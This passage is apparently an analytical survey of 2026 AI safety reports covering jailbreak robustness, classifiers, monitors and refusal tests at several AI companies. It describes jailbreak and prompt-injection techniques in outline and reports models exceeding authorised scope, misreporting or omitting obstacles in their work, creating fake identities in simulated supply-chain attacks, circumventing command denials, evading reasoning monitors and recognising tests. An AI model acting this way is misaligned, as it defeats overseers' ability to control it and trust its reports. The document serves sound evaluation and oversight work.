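The distinction is useful but rough. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, and Log4Shell was a flaw in such software. Some defenders need to inspect commercial software but have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that its rule blocks some innocent work.

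Its own capability tests give a better reason for permitting searches of source code. On a set of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The public can already search source code with Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 adds little. The models differ much more at writing exploits, which the classifiers still block. Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

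To check the rule, Anthropic sampled real requests that its probes had flagged as vulnerability searches, then used a language model to label them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5 did at launch. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the forbidden searches in binaries. The sample excluded any requests the probes missed, so the test may overstate how many forbidden searches the full system catches.

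A separate test covered defensive work such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to an attack. Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a model to select purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. People may give a stronger model longer and more complicated work than they gave the older models in this test, which gives a classifier more chances to flag it by mistake.

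The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's benchmark results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes jobs on a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber safeguards being triggered by tasks unrelated to hacking.

That figure understates how often the classifiers fired, since the fallback model can still complete some of the tasks it receives. If the fallback's success rate on diverted tasks were 20 points lower than Fable 5.1's, a loss of 5.1 points would mean that the classifiers had diverted about a quarter of all the tasks. If the fallback failed every task that Fable 5.1 would have completed, the share would be much smaller. Either way, a programmer who does no security work would notice the difference.

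### The revised automated attacker

Anthropic also reran its internal automated attacker, which succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, so the two models were about equally robust. The company had reported 5% for Fable 5 in June, but the lower figure is not evidence of an improvement.

Anthropic had changed the test, removing two tasks that no longer worked in a more secure sandbox and adding seven others, so the average now covers a different mix of tasks. It had also introduced a monitor for sandbox escape attempts and upgraded the grader model that looks for reward hacking, meaning runs that pass the automatic check without really achieving the goal. A better grader could reject successes that the old one had accepted, which would lower the success rate even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

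Running the test eight times per model makes the average more precise for these tasks but is little evidence of how the models would perform on other tasks or against other attackers. Anthropic reran Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 under the new conditions, so comparisons among the models in the September card are sound.

The attacker doesn't refuse requests and can write code, so, like Trajectory Labs' second model, it could complete part of a task itself and get only the rest from its target. The card doesn't report how many tasks the attacker could complete without a target. If it could complete 2% alone, only about 2.5 points of the 4.5% would reflect help from Fable 5.1.

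### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos but widened access to Mythos. In September it had directed security professionals to Opus 5 and promised them Mythos 5.1 "in the near future". By November they could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives defenders an alternative to rewording requests that trigger Fable's classifiers.

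The September robustness figures don't apply to the new model, because a new network needs a newly trained probe. For split tasks, the policy on what a model may do matters more than which model it is. As long as Fable is allowed to explain flaws and write fixes, someone can ask for those pieces separately.

The answers to the permitted requests may be getting more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from the new system card in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to produce research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure covers the model's contribution to a whole project in a different field, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But if the trend also holds in cybersecurity, Anthropic will have to retest its claim about weaker models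 with each release.

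## OpenAI's layered safeguards from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI protects its strongest models with safeguards similar to Anthropic's, and it strengthened these safeguards during 2026 as the models became better at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, Terra and Luna (from most to least capable), which launched in July. OpenAI rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons. It released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

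### How the layers work together

OpenAI trains its models to refuse to develop advanced malware or attack other people's live systems. The models may still do ordinary security work, such as teaching cybersecurity, debugging code and helping a person look for vulnerabilities.

Outside the model, a fast classifier checks whether each message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If a message does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This check is stricter than the main model's trained refusals. For users without special access, it also blocks some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

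With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which work like Anthropic's probes. When the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or resumes. A false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly.

OpenAI measured how many risky examples GPT-5.6's monitoring caught in a deliberately difficult set. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the monitoring missed about one cyber example in five. It caught 74.9% of the cyber examples from the prompt and 79.8% from the answer. If these figures cover the same examples and the two checks fail independently, together they should catch

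1 − (1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) = 94.9%

The actual figure is less than a point higher than the figure for answers alone, which suggests that the same examples get past both checks. OpenAI tries to avoid such overlap between other layers by training the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, but it doesn't report how well this works.

The company also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safeguards are therefore stricter, but they may not be more accurate, because blocking more harmless requests could also raise the count. OpenAI acknowledges the extra friction and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

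Other systems look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, asking the user to apply for vetted access, or banning the account. Businesses that use the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also trained a second, more cautious refusal boundary into the model. OpenAI switches this boundary on for accounts it considers risky and gives the monitoring systems more context about those accounts.

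Vetted defenders get looser limits through the Daybreak Blue programme. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate a flaw, with default access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for simulated attacks on a client's systems rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so a stolen Daybreak account would be valuable to an attacker. OpenAI plans for compromised accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

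### What the 83% figure measured

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks for more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

Because jailbreaks can make a model less capable, OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require hundreds of actions with software tools. The score is the share of tasks the model solved.

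| Jailbreak | Blocking | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Presumably off | 83.6% |
| Best universal jailbreak | Off | 83.0% |
| Same jailbreak | On, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak | On, after further fixes | 0% |

The 83% comes from a run with blocking switched off, so it isn't the jailbreak's success rate against the finished product. The model solved almost the same share of tasks without a jailbreak, which shows that the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. It also means the trained refusals can't have been stopping many tasks in that configuration, so the 83% doesn't show that the jailbreak defeated them.

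The 10% figure is the better guide to how the layers performed together. With blocking on, the attacker solved about an eighth as many tasks as with blocking off. That result came from internal testing before OpenAI had finished the safeguards, so it doesn't measure the attacker's success rate against the launched product. The final 0% better reflects the launch safeguards, but it covers only one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop, so it doesn't show how the product would withstand a new one.

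Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the system for more than a month. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see the classifiers' decisions immediately, which an ordinary attacker couldn't do. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were.

### The UK AISI's universal jailbreaks

UK AISI had similar access to GPT-5.6, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. In every round before launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

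UK AISI separately tested the model's abilities, and the results suggest what an attacker could do with such a jailbreak. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The attacker started inside the simulated network, which was smaller than a real company's and had no active defenders.

OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. UK AISI kept succeeding after repeated fixes, which suggests that OpenAI was fixing individual jailbreaks faster than it was removing the underlying weakness. These results are stronger evidence about new attacks than the 0% on CyberGym, because UK AISI could adapt to each change.

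OpenAI replies that jailbreaks are endemic to AI models, and that giving trusted testers more information than real attackers have helps it find and fix weaknesses sooner. Someone who can read why a classifier blocked a prompt can correct the prompt much faster than someone who sees only the block, so a criminal would probably need longer than UK AISI did. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

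UK AISI's earlier test of GPT-5.5, in which it took six hours to develop a jailbreak, left more doubt about whether OpenAI's fix worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak got prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings. A configuration problem then kept UK AISI from verifying OpenAI's patch, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. With GPT-5.6, UK AISI could attack the safeguards again after they were changed.

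### GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate

OpenAI put more effort into GPT-6 Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks, and had more reason to, because Astra could attack well-protected software without human guidance. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections and write a working exploit. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Experts supervised the work but weren't allowed to contribute ideas.

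OpenAI then tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models, including GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model refused:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

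On cybersecurity, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The margins of error are about five and three points respectively, so chance can't explain the difference. But cybersecurity was still Astra's weakest category, and it is the only field in which OpenAI rated the model Critical.

These figures describe the model layer alone, so they don't mean that 8.5% of attacks would succeed against the product. Because the test is static, they are also weak evidence of how the model would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

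The comparison with Sol exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI told the attacking models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the jailbreak set targets weaknesses like Sol's. Sol answered 94.3% of severe requests safely in OpenAI's ordinary biology test, but refused only 10.3% of requests in the jailbreak set. A set written to defeat Astra would probably lower Astra's score too.

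OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose prompts it hadn't used for training, in case Astra had simply learned the attacks it was trained on. The company doesn't give separate scores for the two halves, but the combined refusal rate was 91.5%. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused at least about 83% of those from the unfamiliar one. That is still well above Sol's overall score.

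Astra also did better than earlier models in OpenAI's multi-turn test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers. Those attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, so this result is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Astra still answered 97.8% of harmless requests in the ordinary biology test, slightly fewer than Sol's 98.9%, so its scores don't come from refusing almost everything. By contrast, OpenAI says that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model released later in September, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

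### Tests of Astra's whole system

OpenAI's internal red-teamers attacked Astra together with its other safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, but cyber jailbreaks from earlier tests, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on that benchmark. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which a fixed test of old jailbreaks would have missed. OpenAI added fixes for them.

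Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour the policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had first looked for prohibited answers to several test questions, then checked the most important attacks on longer tasks. The two sets of results are therefore hard to compare, and narrower jailbreaks could still exist.

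OpenAI lists no attack by UK AISI in its account of Astra's jailbreak testing. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so if it had tried and failed to break Astra's, that would have been much better evidence of progress than the private firms' results.

SecureBio tested the safeguards for biology. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it missed fell by about half. It also refused or blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Some of the answers it gave to requests it should have refused may have been of little use, because SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that such answers vary in risk.

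### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

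These are alignment failures. Unlike jailbreaks, they can happen when the user has asked for nothing harmful. One alignment test that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra measures whether a model tries to get around a second model's denial of a command during ordinary office work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. A classifier that looks for malicious requests would have little to detect in such a case.

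Jailbreak resistance is not among the reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model over its alignment results, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra.

For models at the Critical level, OpenAI's safety case has to cover both dangers, because a model that can break into protected systems could do damage on its own. GPT-6 Astra therefore has a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model without delaying it, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

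Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The concern applies equally to jailbreak tests, because OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient based on an internal report, and the public gets a summary without the details that might help attackers.

### Weaker refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

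OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had worsened, and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting the decline plainly and said the problem was partly mitigated.

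Changing which requests a model refuses doesn't necessarily make it harder to deceive. If it refuses more kinds of request, some disguised attacks will fail because even the disguised version is now forbidden. But the model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and an attacker can look for a disguise that is still allowed. The change could restore much of a test score without restoring the earlier model's ability to recognise an attack.

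SecureBio found weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off. This was also a step back from GPT-6 Astra, which hadn't shown this weakness in the equivalent test. A new model can therefore lose resistance its predecessor had, even when the developer uses similar safeguards.

OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, a week after SecureBio's preliminary report. The updated model got a perfect score on the same benchmark, but OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had objected to, so the score doesn't show how far the improvement extends.

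GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the problems reported for GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. The available results don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra directly with GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on it.

### Objections to OpenAI's safety claims

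The security company Socket thought OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra was too favourable. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement left out independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other programs depend on.

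The objection is about emphasis, because OpenAI did publish the results in the system card. Six days after launch, it also revised the card's alignment section to say that a test with no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision partly answers the objection, but someone who read only the announcement would still have missed the independent findings.

Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, also raised the concern that OpenAI had presented the model as better aligned while acknowledging that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed these instructions in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model with that much control might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts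 out of its written reasoning.

In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that could read only the model's actions were much less reliable at catching unwanted behaviour than monitors that could read its reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers will find unwanted behaviour harder to catch.

OpenAI replies that Astra evaded its monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to, and that it is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But the evidence for the second claim includes alignment tests, and OpenAI warns that Astra sometimes recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, and Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI didn't seem to have any plan to fix this.

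The loss probably matters less for jailbreaks, because OpenAI's misuse classifiers read the conversation and the model's activations. They can still block a harmful answer when the written reasoning reveals nothing.

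## What Google and xAI report with Gemini and Grok

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also publish safety documents for their models, Gemini and Grok. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, Google puts its full results for a frontier model in a safety report and summarises them in a shorter model card. xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, promises a detailed card for each frontier model on its *Trust & Safety* page.

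### Google's cards and framework reports

Gemini model cards often rely on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach and safety policies, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card for its methods. This avoids repetition, but readers need both documents to understand what a score means.

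The model behind a product can also change after a business has read its card. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*. Gemini 3.8 Flash has its own card and may differ in its safety behaviour.

The longer reports follow Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. Google decides which dangers matter most by imagining how someone might misuse the model and estimating the harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of Google's own experts, and calls them "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical evidence.

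Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the coverage of the safeguards separately from their robustness. Coverage is how much harmful material the safeguards catch when nobody is trying to evade them, and robustness is how well they resist jailbreaks. A classifier could do well on coverage and badly on robustness, as the 2025 retest of 12 published defences showed.

Google tested coverage for cybersecurity and for all four kinds of weapon, and robustness for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. It also assessed Argon's capacity for harmful manipulation, but the chapter on misuse safeguards has no section on manipulation, so the jailbreak results shouldn't be read as covering it. The omission would fit the framework if Google judged that Argon was below the critical level for manipulation.

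### Argon's nearly twofold improvement

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and made it generally available on 13 October, the day it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to Future AGI, Google said Argon refused dangerous requests better than earlier Gemini models and that violations on an adversarial test set had nearly halved.

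The improvement is relative to an earlier model, so it doesn't show how often Argon fails. If violations halved, the rate could have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. In ten independent tries, an attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if each try had a 20% chance of success, but only about a 10% chance if each had a 1% chance.

For prompt injection, Google did publish an absolute rate. Future AGI reports that attacks succeeded against Argon 0.7% of the time "across 15 adaptive attempts" on a Gray Swan benchmark. The wording is ambiguous. If 0.7% is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, each independent try succeeds about 0.05% of the time. If 0.7% is the success rate per try, an attacker has about a 10% chance over 15 tries:

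1 − (1 − 0.007)^15 ≈ 10%

The first reading is more likely, because Anthropic also reports its results on a Gray Swan benchmark as the chance of success within 15 tries. If it is right, Argon's 0.7% is close to the 1.0% Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1.

Google later reported a 0.0% attack success rate for its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. If the benchmark contained 1,804 attacks, as Anthropic's did, and none succeeded, the true success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.17%, even if the attacks were independent. Both results concern prompt injection, so neither shows how well the models resist jailbreaks.

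### Safeguards outside Gemini

Google uses three further safeguards to protect Argon against cyber and biological misuse. Smaller models screen each request along with the conversation so far, probes check Argon's activations for signs of dangerous knowledge, and monitoring can stop an agent while it is working. One aim of these safeguards is to catch dangerous requests disguised as harmless stories. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar arrangements.

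These safeguards are separate from the filters that businesses can adjust when they use Gemini through the API. The adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off unless the business turns them on. Google's protections against a few core harms, such as child abuse material, are always on. A test of Gemini with every filter on would therefore overstate the protection in an application that uses the default settings.

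Future AGI argues that Gemini resists single harmful requests well but is weaker when an attacker escalates gradually over a conversation, except where Argon's cyber and biology screening applies. The company sells filters against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It gives no test results of its own on current Gemini models and cites 2024 Microsoft research on an older Gemini Pro. The weakness is plausible, since Fable 5.1 also did much worse in conversations about self-harm than on single prompts, but this is weak evidence of how large the weakness is in Argon.

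Some users get Argon without these limits. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to vetted cyber defenders, with no guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. Carbon also went to defenders first, from late October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November.

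TrustList includes some of Google's scores for Carbon, such as 54.8% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The score is an absolute rate, but Google ran the test without guardrails, so it measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. To estimate what a user could get, Google would have to run the same test with the guardrails on and an attacker trying to get past them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 on CyberGym.

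### Outside tests of Gemini

Google's report on Argon has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. For Gemini 3, Google said that outsiders had tested the model but didn't name them. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, objected that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's account, even if their full reports took longer. Even that modest check is impossible with anonymous testers, because nobody can ask them how long the test lasted or which safeguards were on.

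Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing for Carbon, according to TrustList. Taking part gives officials a chance to find problems, but it doesn't show what they tested. A model can also go through such testing with known weaknesses, as GPT-5.6 did with UK AISI.

### Grok's refusal test and input filters

xAI divides the dangers of its models into malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) introduced a refusal test that the company reused for later models. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it measures whether the model will help with serious crimes that xAI's policy prohibits, such as creating or distributing child sexual abuse material.

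xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains the method. xAI gives the model single requests from an internal set, and a separate model judges whether Grok assisted or refused. In its simplest form, the result is

answer rate = harmful requests Grok assisted with ÷ all harmful requests

A lower rate is better. This kind of judgement, like the older grading that Souly and colleagues criticised, may count a useless answer as assistance. It may also miss practical detail that follows a refusal.

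Running the same requests with and without a jailbreak shows how much that jailbreak weakens the model's refusals. For example, the model might answer 2% of the requests without the jailbreak and 10% with it, a rise of eight percentage points. The rate can also fall, because a model trained on well-known jailbreaks may recognise their wording and refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

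xAI tests refusals on the underlying model, but Grok 4.1 also has input filters, which reject some requests before the model answers. The card's examples of what they cover are biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI introduces these with "such as", so the absence of hacking from the list doesn't show that the filters ignore it.

xAI trains the filters on real and synthetic requests and uses Grok to apply various attacks to them. The approach, which resembles Anthropic's, can teach a filter to recognise many disguises, but probably only ones resembling those that Grok produces. Unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, an input filter also can't check the answer.

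### The newer Grok cards

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, assesses malicious use, loss of control, and whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Users can run Grok 4.20 as one agent or as several working together. xAI tested it as a single agent unless the card states otherwise, so most of the results don't directly describe the version with several agents. That version could be less safe, because the agents could divide a harmful task, or safer, because they could check one another.

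xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a different emphasis. Its stated main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, including strengths and limitations, so that people can judge where it is most useful. xAI also writes there that it doesn't restrict any legitimate use. That is harder to apply to cybersecurity than it sounds, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports evaluations of the final deployed version of the model unless it says otherwise. This avoids a problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, where SecureBio's first results described a version that OpenAI then changed. Grok's input filters may still not have been on during the evaluations, because they are separate from the model and a developer can test it without them.

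xAI says that Grok 4.6 never silently falls back to another model. Without a fallback like the one in Anthropic's Fable models, an attacker has no weaker second model to target, but a harmless request that a filter blocks may get no answer at all.

### Comparing Google's and xAI's refusal results

Both companies measure how often their models fail to refuse harmful requests. The results still can't be used to rank the models:

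| | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Change in violations from earlier Gemini models | Whether the model assisted or refused |
| Requests | An adversarial test set | An internal set of single requests |
| Grader | Not named in Future AGI's account | A separate model |
| Outside filters | Not specified in Future AGI's account | Off, because xAI tests the underlying model |

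Even if Google published Argon's violation rate, a gap between it and xAI's figure could reflect differences in the test requests more than differences between the models. Google might have chosen prompts that earlier Gemini models often handled badly, while xAI's set might contain many requests for help with obvious crimes. A 5% failure rate on the first set could then reflect better safeguards than a 2% rate on the second. For the rates to be comparable, the graders would also have to agree on whether a vague or partly helpful answer counts as a failure.

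The system prompt could also affect the comparison, as it did for Fable 5.1, so a model tested without one could look much worse for that reason alone.

Google's result supports the narrower conclusion that Argon did better than the older models on the test Google used. xAI's reuse of one refusal test also makes Grok models easier to compare with each other, provided the grader and settings haven't changed. To compare the two companies' models, someone would have to run the same requests on both with the same grader and state which safeguards were on.

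### Disputes over late and thin reports

Both companies have released a leading model without a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to publish such information, first to the US government in 2023 and then at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't published one a week later.

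The card that followed was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report when the final version of the model became fully available.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a launch. Google tied its full report to the final version, but people were already using the preview and could have been harmed by its weaknesses. A preview can help find faults before a wider release, but users can judge the risk only if they know what the company has already tested.

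Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a single "published or updated" date for each card, so it doesn't show how late a card was. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, well after the dispute. Argon's card is dated 13 October 2026, about two weeks after Google began giving the model to vetted defenders, but an earlier version may have existed.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days later that xAI said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. That date marks its last update, so xAI may have published an earlier version.

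The missing information mattered to businesses choosing a model. Microsoft warns on its Grok 4 page that, in its own tests, the model was less aligned than others it sold through the same service. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The warning is more credible because Microsoft was selling access to Grok 4 and had a commercial reason to play down its faults.

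Both launches predate California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act sets a deadline for transparency reports, so promising a "forthcoming" report would no longer be enough. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated two days before the end of 2025, says that the company complies with the act. But the act doesn't require a refusal score or a jailbreak test, so a report could meet the deadline and still be as thin as the one Bankston criticised.

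## DeepSeek-V4-Pro and safeguards in open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an open-weight model in April 2026. Most of the safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe depend on the developer running the model.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A downloaded copy of the model includes its trained refusals but not the classifiers, account checks or monitoring. A business that hosts the model can add its own filters, but an attacker running their own copy has no reason to.

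The developer of an open-weight model also can't make users adopt a fix. After Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it for every user. DeepSeek can publish a corrected model, but the copies people have already downloaded will still have the flaw.

Users can also train the refusals away. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, found that the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, were "illusory and easily removed". They reached the same conclusion about GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, whose developers let customers fine-tune them (train them further on the customers' own data). So closed models can have the same weakness, partly because trained refusals are shallow. But OpenAI can screen the training data or close its fine-tuning service, whereas DeepSeek can't control what someone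 does with a downloaded copy.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI, Gleave's non-profit, tested how well V4-Pro's refusals withstood an attacker with little skill. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every request when they asked directly. They then tried three types of attack:

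| Type of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain, but V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test that used only direct requests.

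The success of the public jailbreak is the most damaging result for DeepSeek. The jailbreak had circulated since the previous model, V3.2, and worked on V4-Pro without changes. Even a static test of known attacks would have caught it. Struppek and colleagues concluded that any updates DeepSeek had made to the safeguards had failed to address it.

The attacks went through DeepSeek's official API, so any filters running there failed to stop them. DeepSeek could still add filters to that service, but someone with a downloaded copy can use the same jailbreak indefinitely.

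The attacks are "low-skill" in that they need no expertise in machine learning, but specialists carried them out. An amateur might take longer than 15 minutes to find and try a public jailbreak, though this difference matters little once somebody has shared one that works.

The test doesn't establish how much the answers would help a real attacker. That depends on the difference

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

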